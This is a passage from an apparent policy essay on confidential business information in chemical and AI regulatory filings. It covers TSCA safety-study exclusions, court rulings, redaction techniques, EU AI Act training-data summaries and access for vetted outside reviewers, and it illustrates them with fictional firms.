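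A fee for each claim would discourage firms from claiming confidentiality out of habit, and the Hampshire study noted that it could also pay for reviews. But the money would have to reach the reviewers. From 2004 to 2008, the fees for premanufacture notices covered only about 11% of the programme's cost and went to the Treasury instead of EPA. A flat fee would also burden small companies more, and it would fall equally on good and bad claims unless EPA refunded it for the claims it upheld. With refunds, the fee would become a modest penalty for claims that fail.

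TSCA now has a criminal penalty for knowingly false statements, but a firm that exaggerates the harm from disclosure has usually not told a provable lie. A civil fine for claims with no reasonable basis would cover more of these cases. It should spare honest mistakes on close questions, or cautious firms might not claim protection for real secrets. EPA would have to review a claim before fining the firm, and with roughly 7,400 cases waiting, a firm might expect that to take years.

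## Keeping safety studies outside protection

A regulator has fewer claims to check if the law makes some information ineligible for secrecy. Section 14(b)(2) of TSCA excludes safety studies from the protection that section 14 otherwise gives CBI, so a firm cannot hide a bad toxicity result by showing that rivals would profit from it.

The rule covers studies of any chemical that is already offered for sale or that requires testing or an advance notice under TSCA. So it applies to a new chemical's studies as soon as the firm files its premanufacture notice, perhaps years before the first sale.

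### What counts as a health and safety study

TSCA defines a health and safety study as "any study of any effect" of a chemical or mixture on health or the environment. The definition includes "underlying information" and lists examples such as epidemiological, toxicological, clinical and ecological studies, studies of workers' exposure, and any test performed under TSCA. EPA gives "underlying" its dictionary meaning, describing something on which something else is based. In a fish test, that would include the concentrations, the number of fish in each tank and the number that died. A reader with these figures can redo the statistics, which is impossible for the many device summaries that omit even the sample size.

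A firm may still withhold information from a study if it would disclose how the firm makes or processes the chemical or, if the product is a mixture, the proportion of each ingredient. Congress gave formulas as an example of information that might disclose a process.

Some studies also stay restricted for reasons unrelated to business secrecy. Under the federal pesticide law, EPA may release certain data only to people who certify that they are not acting for a company that makes or sells pesticides abroad. EPA keeps that restriction when it uses the same data under TSCA. The restriction is meant to separate foreign competitors from other readers, a distinction that FOIA does not make.

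### The document or the evaluation

A study usually reaches EPA as a report, and the report may contain facts that have little to do with toxicity. EPA's 2023 rule listed several that it does not consider part of the study:

- the name, address and other identifying details of the company that submits it;
- the name of the laboratory, if the laboratory belongs to the company or is closely affiliated with it;
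- internal code names for the chemical;
- the names of laboratory staff, and private details of the people studied;
- plans for developing, advertising or marketing the product, and costs and other financial data.

A firm still has to claim the excluded items as confidential and meet the usual tests. Some commenters asked EPA to exclude more items, but it refused because it could not say that the additional items were never needed to interpret a study.

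In the lawsuit that ended in the D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling, Environmental Defense Fund (2024) argued that a study is the entire document a firm submits, since one dictionary meaning of "study" is a published report. It also argued that Congress had opened "any information" from a study to disclosure, apart from the process and mixture details, and that EPA had no power to add exceptions. The group said that if Congress had wanted to let firms hide "ancillary" facts, it could have written that into the 2016 amendments.

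EPA read "study" more narrowly, to mean the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it. A report can contain other material as well.

The court agreed with EPA. Edwards began with the definition, which identifies a study by what it examines, a chemical's effects. He then turned to section 14(b)(1), under which protected information stays protected even when it appears alongside unprotected information. EDF thought this clause covered only the process and mixture details. But section 14(b)(2) already protects those, so the clause would do nothing on EDF's reading. Congress must have expected study reports to contain other information that a firm could keep secret.

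The court rejected the complaint about invented exceptions for the same reason. The statute's two exceptions apply to information that is part of a study, and a company's name was never part of the study. EPA had left such details out of its definition since at least the early 1980s, and Congress made no substantive change to the provision in 2016. The court inferred that Congress accepted EPA's approach.

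EDF warned that the exclusions would make it harder to judge how reliable a study was or how people might be exposed to the chemical. The court replied that information does not become part of an evaluation just because a reader would find it useful. A marketing plan, for example, may contain clues about a chemical's real-world effects, but it is not evidence from a test of whether the chemical kills water fleas.

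The court's reading fits the text better, but it weakens the rule. If the whole report were open, nobody would have to decide which sentences belonged to the study. Under the narrower definition, firms have to decide this and EPA has to check their decisions, which brings back some of the work that a flat exclusion avoids.

The laboratory's name is the most worrying omission, because a reader has good reason to trust a manufacturer's test of its own product less than an independent one. But the exclusion doesn't cover independent laboratories, so a missing name suggests that the company tested its own chemical.

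EPA probably could not adopt EDF's definition later. Courts must now find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one, and the D.C. Circuit held that the narrower definition is the best reading. Congress would likely have to pass a law to broaden it.

### A public study of a secret chemical

The rule is hardest to apply when a firm publishes a toxicity study but keeps the chemical's name secret. Suppose Larkfield submits its fish test report on the gearbox additive. The table shows which parts of the report the 2024 ruling would protect and which it would not.

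| Item in the report | Can Larkfield claim it as confidential? |
|---|---|
| Test method, concentrations, deaths and conclusions | No |
| Larkfield's own name | Yes |
| The laboratory's name | Only if Larkfield owns it or is closely affiliated with it |
| Larkfield's internal code for the chemical | Yes |
| The cost of the test and the planned launch date | Yes |
| Traces of catalyst that would reveal the manufacturing process | Yes, under the process exception |
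| The chemical's share of a finished lubricant | Yes, under the mixture exception |
| The chemical's exact name | Yes when it files, but the claim might fail if someone requested the report |

Suppose no fish died at any concentration. With the report and the generic name, an outsider can check that the test included enough fish and that the control tanks were normal, but may be unable to tell whether the chemical dissolved. Molecules with long carbon tails often dissolve poorly in water, so most of the additive may have stuck to the glass or floated on the surface. The test would then show only that fish survive in nearly clean water. A careful laboratory would have measured the dissolved amount, and Larkfield could not hide those measurements. If the laboratory didn't take them, the reader needs the tail length, which Larkfield has removed, to spot the problem.

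The missing name also makes it harder to combine evidence, because a reader cannot connect the study to one that another company has published under the molecule's real name. Readers might have used Larkfield's code to link the firm's own papers, but the firm can remove the code as well.

Larkfield's claim that the chemical's name is confidential has a legal weakness. EPA's list of information that is not part of a study includes code names but not the chemical's actual identity, and the court held that a formula can be part of a study. On that basis, Larkfield could withhold the name from the report only if the name disclosed a process or the proportions of a mixture.

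Larkfield would probably argue that the chemical name does disclose a process. Any chemist who sees "dodecyl 4-chlorobenzoate" can guess that the firm combines a chlorinated acid with a twelve-carbon alcohol. But that is a general description, which TSCA does not protect. The name does not reveal the valuable details, which are the catalyst and the temperatures. If being able to guess the ingredients were enough, the exception would cover so many molecules that the rule would rarely apply.

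The question may never be settled, because Larkfield's identity claim is exempt from routine review. EDF objected to that exemption mainly because of safety studies. EPA does check the claim in the notice of commencement, but that notice contains no health data. The studies are in the premanufacture notice, where the name may stay blank until someone requests it.

### Unprotected does not mean published

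Section 14(b)(2) lifts the ban on disclosing a study but does not require EPA to publish it. The D.C. Circuit left the publication of most nonconfidential information to EPA's discretion because Congress had expressly required publication where it wanted it, as it did for EPA's own risk evaluations. If no such requirement covers a study, EPA can keep it in its files until somebody asks for it.

New chemical notices appear to fall under one of those commands. *EPA's Secret Chemical Problem, Unveiled* describes a review of applications for hundreds of chemicals by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and EDF. The groups found that EPA routinely concealed documents, including safety studies, that companies had wrongly claimed as confidential. Both groups were campaigning on the issue, so they are not neutral judges of which claims were wrong. Their lawsuit, filed in March 2020, asked a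 court to make EPA publish timely notices of new applications and disclose the supporting studies (Earthjustice, 2020).

In August 2024, Judge AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington largely accepted their view of the law. According to Wiley's *U.S. District Court in DC Breaks New Ground for TSCA Transparency* (2024), she held that the section on new chemicals gives the public a "freestanding right to information", whether or not EPA is taking regulatory action on the chemical. Confidentiality claims still apply to the notices.

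Accounts differ on how soon EPA must post a filing's nonconfidential contents online. E&E News' *Judge backs enviros on EPA new chemicals disclosure mandates* reports that EPA must post both the contents and a notice of the filing within five business days. The law firm Wiley, in a more detailed account, says the five days apply only to the notice and that the judge found no deadline for posting the contents. An outside toxicologist could read the studies during most of the 90-day review if E&E News is right, but under Wiley's account EPA could post them after the review had ended without missing any deadline.

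Before the groups sued, EPA had given them only some of the material they wanted. The August ruling required EPA to compile a full record of its decisions and rejected EPA's request for judgment in its favour. According to Wiley, the groups won on what the law requires, but the court did not order the release of a particular study.

### Test results on PFAS in plastic containers

A dispute over plastic containers shows how much can depend on the word "effect". Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, treats more than 100 million containers a year with fluorine to stop petrol, pesticides and other contents seeping through the walls. The treatment can accidentally create PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, some toxic. In December 2023 EPA ordered Inhance not to produce nine of these chemicals. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the orders on March 21, 2024, according to EPA's *Orders for a Significant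 New Use of Certain Chemical Substances*.

Two advocacy groups, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Center for Environmental Health (CEH), had meanwhile requested EPA's files on the process. In their complaint, PEER and CEH (2024) said EPA had handed over some documents, many with the test data blacked out. PEER's *EPA Conceals PFAS Health Info as Trade Secret* argued that the agency was wrongly treating health and safety data, including measurements of PFAS in the containers and their contents, as CBI.

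The lawsuit led EPA to ask Inhance to justify its confidentiality claims on 262 documents. The company submitted new public copies of 66 records with fewer redactions. In February 2025 EPA agreed to withhold information on the manufacturing process, testing procedures and customers, but decided to release about 217 other records in full or in part. Most of the disputed material was test data. Inhance sued in April to stop the release. These figures come from Inhance Technologies' *Complaint* (2025).

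Inhance relied on the 2024 ruling to argue that its tests were not health and safety studies because they did not evaluate an effect. The tests measured how much PFAS formed in a container, not what PFAS does to people or the environment. The argument is plausible on the court's wording, but the definition also lists studies of workers' exposure, which may measure contact with a chemical without examining any illness. It would be odd for the law to make public measurements of what a factory worker breathes but not of what a gardener touches. Whether Inhance did the tests "pursuant to" TSCA is also arguable, since the company describes them as its own research, given to EPA under protest.

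A court could resolve the case without deciding any of this, because EPA did not rely on the study rule. EPA found that Inhance had failed to show probable competitive harm, since the results alone would reveal little about its research and EPA had already published similar tests of Inhance products.

Inhance replied that the data would give competitors a benchmark for refining their own processes to reduce PFAS. That may be a real commercial loss, but it would also mean cleaner containers. Under a test based on competitive harm, only the loss counts, which is a good reason for a legislature to exclude safety data from protection outright instead of deciding each case by the likely effect on competition.

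Inhance's lawsuit stopped EPA from releasing the disputed data until the court had ruled. It is unclear whether EPA has released the data since. The only confirmed disclosures are therefore some heavily redacted documents and, according to EPA, the contents of three records it had already produced.

### When disclosure becomes a taking of property

The Constitution limits how far a legislature can extend such a rule. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets, including the data behind a safety study.

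Monsanto had to register its pesticides with EPA and had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its applications. In 1978 Congress changed the pesticide law so that EPA could disclose such data and, with some protection for the original company, use it to assess competitors' products. Monsanto sued. The Court grouped the data by filing date and asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed each group.

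| When Monsanto filed the data | The law on secrecy at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide law made no promise | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA had to keep trade secrets confidential if the firm had marked them | Yes, if it destroyed the secret's value without compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

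When Monsanto made its latest filings, it knew the conditions and could decide whether an American registration was worth the loss of secrecy. The Court treated these filings as a voluntary exchange, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. For the filings from 1972 to 1978, the government had explicitly promised secrecy, and Monsanto had relied on that promise.

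Although the Trade Secrets Act was already in force when Monsanto made its earliest filings, the Court did not regard it as a promise of confidentiality. Pesticides had long caused public concern, so the company should have known that Congress might later favour disclosure. A firm in a heavily regulated industry therefore cannot assume that its data will stay confidential just because the law does not address disclosure.

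The Court also distinguished between two kinds of loss. An owner loses the advantage that made a secret valuable when a rival uses it to copy a product. If customers stop buying a product because they learn that it is harmful, sales fall but nobody has taken a trade secret. This distinction supports safety exceptions, because much of the damage that firms fear from a toxicity result is of the second kind. Inhance, for example, complained that competitors could use its data to advertise the differences between their containers and its own.

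Even if disclosure was a taking, the data would not necessarily have stayed secret. Monsanto had to seek payment rather than an injunction, so Congress could go ahead with disclosure if it was willing to pay the company.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that advance warning does not always protect a disclosure law in court. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the added ingredients of each brand, in descending order by weight, and let its health department publish the lists if that could reduce risks to the public. The companies knew about the rule before they filed, just as Monsanto had after 1978. Yet the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, upheld an order blocking the law.

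Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, did not accept that the companies had made a voluntary exchange. Monsanto had received a registration and a period in which rivals could not freely rely on its data, while Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a lawful product. If that were enough, a state could demand any secret from any business that wanted to stay open. He also thought that the link to public health was weak, since the law covered every added ingredient, harmful or not, and that publishing the ingredients would have destroyed the secrecy of recipes the companies had guarded for decades.

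The Supreme Court has since given some support to Torruella's distinction between selling pesticides and selling cigarettes, though a critic might say that both are just ways of doing business and that he put too much weight on the word "registration". In 2015, when the Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop without payment, it described Monsanto's benefit as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals and refused to treat selling raisins as a comparable privilege. But cigarettes, like pesticides, are plainly dangerous, so the companies might find the tobacco case harder to win today.

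Both cases support safety exceptions like the one in section 14(b)(2). EPA reviews a new chemical before the firm may make it, and TSCA allows evidence about the chemical's effects to be disclosed while protecting the details of manufacture. The tobacco law, by contrast, would have made whole recipes public. Larkfield also can't claim surprise, because the rule on studies was in force when it filed its notice.

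A firm that has relied on a promise of secrecy is in a much stronger position. Federal law has expressly promised secrecy for merger filings since 1976, so a law that opened old filings could lead to claims from companies whose secrets still had value. If Congress created a new notice for AI developers, it could include a safety exception from the start, with little risk of having to pay for disclosure. If it promised complete secrecy and added the exception five years later, it might have to compensate firms for the studies they had filed in the meantime, or keep those studies secret.

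## Writing a public version that outsiders can use

A public version can follow every rule on confidentiality and still be of little use. Larkfield's complies with TSCA, but someone who lives beside the river cannot use it to estimate the danger. How useful a public version is depends largely on who writes it and how they hide each secret.

### Five ways to hide a fact

| Technique | What it hides | What the reader can still use | How a rival can undo it |
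|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The whole item | The surrounding text, and the knowledge that something is missing | Find the item in another document, or calculate it from figures left in |
| Generic description | The exact identity | The family the thing belongs to | Rule out members of the family that don't fit other public facts |
| Numerical range | The exact value | The rough size | Combine it with a range or estimate from another source |
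| Aggregation over several filers | Each firm's share | The total and the trend | Subtract the firms whose figures are known |
| Separate narrative summary | Whatever the writer leaves out | An explanation that a non-specialist can follow | Compare it with the firm's patents, papers and other filings |

Deletion often fails, even though it looks like the safest of these options, because the same fact can be worked out from other numbers that don't seem sensitive. Suppose Larkfield blanks out its production of 40,000 kg a year. An engineering report attached to the notice mentions that 0.5% of output escapes into the water, and the plant's public discharge permit lists the release as 200 kg. A rival can divide 200 by 0.005 to get the production figure.

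Aggregation protects firms well when there are many of them. If a regulator publishes the combined output of two firms, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With three firms, any two that share their numbers can work out the third's. A regulator can refuse to publish totals for small groups, but few companies develop frontier AI, so it would often have nothing to publish. Totals, such as the annual merger statistics, also can't help a reader judge a particular non-objection.

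A narrative summary, such as the one in a 510(k) notice, does not mark where the writer left something out. This makes it hard for readers to recover the confidential information, but it also lets the writer easily abuse the format by omitting more than necessary.

### One compute figure, published three ways

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Suppose a law requires an advance notice for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a fictional developer, Norwick AI, files a notice for a model that will take 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could publish the exact figure, a tenfold band (10²⁶ to 10²⁷), or only the fact that the model is above the threshold.

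A competitor would first work out the cost of the training run. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 278 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $556 million.

The competitor can also estimate how much data Norwick uses. Training a conventional language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. If Norwick has told customers that the model has 2 trillion parameters, each token takes about 12 trillion operations, so 4 × 10²⁶ operations is enough to train on about 33 trillion tokens.

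A safety researcher would use the figure differently. Suppose Norwick's notice relies partly on safety tests of its previous model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The researcher wants to know how much more computation the new model took, because the old tests are less reassuring after a large increase.

| What the regulator publishes | Competitor's estimate of the cost | Competitor's estimate of the data | Size relative to the previous model |
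|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ | $556 million | 33 trillion tokens | Twice as much compute |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $139 million to $1.39 billion | 8 to 83 trillion tokens | Between half and five times as much |
| Above 10²⁶ | At least $139 million | At least 8 trillion tokens | At least half as much |

The band is precise enough for a chart of long-term trends, where models may differ a thousandfold, but too wide to show whether the old tests still apply. The researcher learns almost nothing from "above the threshold" except that Norwick had to file.

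The band may not protect Norwick much either. If a newspaper reports that the company is using 100,000 chips for about 100 days, a competitor with the same assumptions about chips would estimate 3.5 × 10²⁶, close to the true figure. Before choosing a band, a regulator should find out how accurately rivals can already estimate the figure. If they can get within 20%, the band mostly keeps it from people who don't follow the industry closely.

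### Four questions for the reader

One way to judge a public version is to give it to a competent outsider, such as a toxicologist who has worked for neither the firm nor the regulator, and ask four questions:

1. What risk did the regulator consider?
2. What evidence did it rely on?
3. What did that evidence show?
4. Why did the regulator decide not to object?

To pass this test, the public version only has to let an outsider see which step of the argument to doubt. The outsider doesn't have to agree with the decision or be able to repeat the calculations.

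When EPA finds that a new chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, it publishes the case number, the chemical's name or generic name, and a link to a document explaining the decision (Federal Register, 2021). One such document is EPA's *TSCA Section 5(a)(3) Determination for Premanufacture Notice (PMN) P-16-0486* (2019). Its opening passages define what EPA was judging, and some meet the test better than others.

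| Passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical is a "site-limited intermediate" for making a refrigerant precursor | Passes on the risk | The firm makes the chemical and uses it up at one site, so a reader would worry about workers and neighbours before customers |
| "Generic: Polychloropropane" | Passes in part | The reader learns the family but not the molecule |
| Manufacture, use and disposal are as "described in the PMN" | Fails on the evidence | The reader has to find the notice, where the firm may have removed the details |
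| EPA looked for other known uses and "found none" | Passes on the result, fails on the evidence | The sentence does not name the sources that EPA searched |
| "Not likely to present an unreasonable risk" | Fails on the reason | This is the legal conclusion, and the reason has to come from the risk assessment behind it |

The generic name is more informative than it looks. Propane has three carbon atoms and eight hydrogens, and a polychloropropane has chlorine in place of at least two of the hydrogens. There are 27 ways to do that, not counting mirror images. A chemist can rule out the compounds on the public inventory, which would not have needed a notice, and then those that nobody would use to make a refrigerant. A rival refrigerant maker might get down to two or three candidates. A member of the public probably couldn't, so the generic name may conceal the molecule mainly from the public,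 although it is meant to conceal it from competitors.

EPA's *Chemicals Determined Not Likely to Present an Unreasonable Risk*, an online list of these decisions, is much less informative on its own. It uses a standard sentence about injury "to health or the environment", which could mean any risk, and attributes the finding to "the risk assessment presented" without describing it. The reader has to open the linked determination to learn anything about the particular chemical.

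It is possible to answer all four questions without giving away much. For Larkfield's additive, EPA could write:

> We considered whether releases into one river could harm fish. An independent laboratory exposed fish to the dissolved chemical for four days, and none died at the highest concentration. We expect the concentration in the river to be 100 to 1,000 times lower than that, so we did not object.

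The paragraph contains no exact name, production volume or release figure. A rival who knew the tested concentration and the river's flow could estimate Larkfield's releases only to within a factor of ten. A critic could still make a useful objection, for instance that a four-day test is too short for a chemical that builds up in fat.

### Who should write it

The firm can redact its own filing most easily, as FDA argued in 1999, but it wants the product to look safe. The firm also can't answer the fourth question, because only the regulator knows why it did not object. The regulator's staff can answer it, but they have little time, face prosecution if they release too much, and have reasons to make a hasty review sound thorough.

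The best arrangement is probably for the firm to write the account of its product and tests, and for the regulator to check it against the full file and add its own reasoning. The European Union does something close to this for food safety. Its procedures are approvals rather than pure notices, but it also has to publish companies' studies without revealing their trade secrets.

The EU's courts had already favoured disclosure. Several members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for unpublished cancer studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. EFSA withheld the sections on methods and the discussion of results, arguing that outsiders did not need them to check its assessment. In *Hautala v EFSA* (2019), the EU's General Court annulled the refusal. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information on emissions into the environment, and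 farmers who spray a pesticide release it on purpose. The court held that the public is entitled to know what is released and to understand how the release could affect the environment. It ruled the same way that day in *Tweedale v EFSA*, which concerned toxicity studies of glyphosate.

These rulings have limits. In a 2016 case brought by Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network, the Court of Justice held that the presumption covers foreseeable emissions from normal use of a pesticide, but not every document with some connection to emissions. The people who won in 2019 had requested particular studies and gone to court after being refused.

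The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381*, adopted in June 2019, made publication the default. According to the European Parliament, EFSA must publish the supporting data once it has checked that an application is valid, unless the applicant asks for confidential treatment and shows that publication could harm its interests. Outsiders can therefore read the studies while EFSA is still assessing them. Under TSCA, EPA is supposed to announce each new chemical notice within five business days, but it announced those from late 2025 after the standard review period had ended.

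*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* requires a company that wants secrecy to show that disclosure could harm its interests "to a significant degree". Possible harm is easier to prove than the probable harm that TSCA requires, so an American chemical maker faces a harder test, at least as the laws are written. If the applicant disputes EFSA's assessment of its claim, it can ask for a second decision, and the information stays secret until EFSA makes one. An applicant with weak claims can gain some time this way, but only for the disputed items, because the rest of the file is already public.

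For genetically modified food, the public gets several texts by different writers. The company identifies the parts of its file it wants kept secret, gives a justification that EFSA can verify, and supplies a summary in a standard form. EFSA then publishes its opinion without the confidential details, and anyone has 30 days to comment. Comparing the company's summary with the underlying studies and the regulator's reasoning gives readers a much better check than reading any one of them alone.

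The environmental law group ClientEarth warned in *Reform of the General Food Law* (2018) that the Commission's original proposal could narrow the public's existing right to obtain documents on request. Any scheme of automatic publication carries this risk, because an agency may come to treat the version it has published as the most that anyone can have, even though a court might have ordered it to release more, as in the glyphosate case.

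### The EU's summaries of AI training data

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data no later than the day they put the model on the EU market. The developer writes the summary, using a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form combines several of the five techniques, and how much a developer must disclose depends on the source of the data:

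- For text, the developer ticks one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- It names each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on).
- For data it has licensed from rights holders, it says only whether it has any and of what type.
- For websites it has copied, it describes the kinds of site and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
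- It states whether it trained on its users' data, and names any publicly available AI models that it used to generate training data.

The developer does not have to reveal the exact mix of sources. The Commission says that it balanced trade secrets against the rights of people whose work or personal data might be in the training set, and asked for detail only where those people need it. Licensed data gets little space because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about it. But this approach makes the summary less useful for other purposes. A newspaper can check whether its site is among the largest sources, but the owner of a small blog probably won't find it on the list and will have to ask the developer. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions but does not require it.

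The Commission's middle size band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. Open Future (2024), in a civil society proposal for the form, had asked for the total number of tokens and the number and size of the datasets. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the published summaries, found six models in the top band, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top band protects the secret thoroughly but gives readers almost no information, since it includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as well as SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face with 3 billion parameters.

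The first developers to comply were mostly small and open ones. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each against up to 242 criteria covering transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether a reader can find and understand it).

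| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

In response to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote in its document that the company "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This is boilerplate, since it would be equally true of any dataset. However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as its summary under the AI Act, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the company meant it as one.

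The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. Even if a developer scored perfectly, a safety researcher could not tell how much of the training text was about, say, biology.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can write these summaries, well-funded laboratories can too. This answers the complaint about paperwork but not the one about secrecy, because small teams that give their models away have much less to lose by describing their data.

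Some large developers have since complied. By July 2026 Maynard counted eleven models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic and Mistral had not used the form, and xAI did so later. Coverage is also incomplete within companies. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models that need a summary but whose summaries its researchers could not find, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

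The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026. Later that month it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check the model's training data work by work, so an omission might go unnoticed for a long time.

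Developers sometimes give vague answers because the law doesn't require specific ones, so lawmakers who want numbers have to require them. California's training data law requires only a "high-level summary", and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as correspondingly broad.

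### Missing results and mismatched redactions

A summary can pass the four-question test and still mislead. Suppose Larkfield ran three fish tests. In two, no fish died, but in the third, which lasted a month, a quarter did. Larkfield's summary describes the first two accurately, explains why they are reassuring, and leaves out the third because the firm considers it unrepresentative. A reader can identify the risk, the evidence, the result and the reason, but cannot tell that a test is missing.

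The regulator can prevent this by publishing a numbered list of every study in the file, with a line on what each one found. The firm can still argue that a study was flawed, but it has to do so in public. The list must come from the file, not the summary, and someone at the regulator must confirm that it is complete. The same approach would work for an AI developer that ran a safety test five times and reported only the best result, if the developer had to file all five.

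Mismatched redactions, where one document shows what another hides, give away a secret that the firm was entitled to keep. They usually happen because different people prepare the documents, perhaps years apart. A firm can reduce the risk by keeping a single list of its protected facts, including any figures that could be used to calculate them, and searching every document for them before filing. The regulator should run the same search across the firm's older filings. If the search shows that a fact is already public, the better response is to reject the confidentiality claim and restore the missing passage.

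## Giving vetted outsiders access to the full filing

Readers of a public copy have to take some of it on trust, however carefully the firm and its regulator write it. For example, the suggested paragraph on Larkfield's fish tests gives a margin of safety but omits the release figure behind it. Controlled access lets a few outsiders check such figures without making them public. The outsiders read the complete filing after accepting conditions on what they do with it.

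### From the application to the published conclusion

Before a university toxicologist can read Larkfield's whole notice, the regulator has to decide who qualifies for access. It could admit members of certain professions, people on a list, or anyone with the right skills and a specific question. A list takes the least work, but a regulator that writes its own list can leave out its critics. Criteria based on expertise and secure handling are harder to abuse.

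The regulator then checks for conflicts of interest. The toxicologist may be too lenient if she owns shares in Larkfield, or too harsh if she consults for a rival lubricant maker, and she may also give the rival the formula. The regulator could bar her from working on gearbox additives for two years afterwards, but in a small field that condition might put off most of the people who understand the subject.

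Next she signs an undertaking to use the information only for her review and not to share it. Damages are a weak penalty against an individual: if the length of the carbon tail is worth $5 million to Larkfield, a toxicologist can't repay the loss. Her university could also sign and accept liability, and the regulator could refuse her future access if she broke the undertaking. The undertaking should leave her free to report a danger to the authorities.

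Where an outside reviewer reads the file affects both the risk of a leak and the quality of the review. In a supervised room, on the regulator's computer, she can't easily copy anything, but she also can't run her own software or show a puzzling result to a colleague. Those limits may not matter for one fish study, but they would matter a lot for an AI developer's test records, which can run to millions of words.

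Someone also has to vet her notes. If Larkfield does it, the firm learns what its critic is looking for and has a motive to call criticism a secret. The regulator should do it instead, and Larkfield should be able to point out particular facts it considers confidential. Some cases will still be hard. Suppose she concludes that the fish test was uninformative because a molecule with a twelve-carbon tail barely dissolves. She can leave out the number, but if she says the chemical dissolves poorly, a rival can still infer that the tail is probably long. The regulator would have to weigh that disclosure against the value of the warning.

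Larkfield may simply dislike her conclusion. It should be able to request the removal of protected facts but not block the conclusion, and it should have a short deadline because the review is most useful before the waiting period ends.

### Four legal models

Section 14(d) of TSCA lists people to whom EPA must disclose CBI. Contractors can see it if EPA considers that necessary for their work under the Act. States, local governments and tribes can request it to administer or enforce a law, if an agreement ensures that they will protect it about as well as EPA does. (Merger law, by contrast, denies access to state attorneys general.) Government health and environmental professionals, and doctors and nurses treating a patient, can get it if they explain their need in writing and sign a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, medical staff, poison centres and first responders get the information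 immediately, and have to complete the paperwork afterwards only if the firm asks for it.

These rules mostly help people who are enforcing a law or responding to an exposure. To get access, a doctor, for example, must reasonably suspect that someone has been exposed to the chemical. A toxicologist who wants to check EPA's forecast before anyone makes the chemical fits none of the categories unless EPA hires her.

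Scientific advisory panels bring in outsiders earlier. FDA uses them for some devices, mainly those that need full approval rather than a 510(k) notice. Panel members become temporary government employees, disclose their finances and are subject to the criminal law on conflicts of interest, though FDA can waive a conflict if it needs the person's expertise. FDA can close the part of a meeting that deals with trade secrets, but the panel usually discusses and votes on the device in public. The company may face an unfavourable vote, though FDA doesn't have to follow it.

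When an agency sues to block a merger, its evidence may include the prices and plans of the merging firms' rivals. The merging firms have to answer that evidence, but the rivals don't want them to read it. Judges therefore use protective orders. An outside-counsel-only order lets the firms' external lawyers and experts read the documents but forbids them to share the contents with their clients. Courts sometimes give a company's own lawyers access too. The risk is that even an honest lawyer who has seen a rival's prices can't forget them when helping to set the company's own. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), the Federal Circuit held that access should depend on whether a lawyer takes part in competitive decisions, such as setting prices, rather than on whether the lawyer is an employee.

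The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closest to what the toxicologist wants. Under Article 40, researchers can apply for the internal data of very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator decides whether they qualify. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but the platform must then propose an alternative.

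| Model | Who admits the reader | What the reader can do with the findings | Main penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
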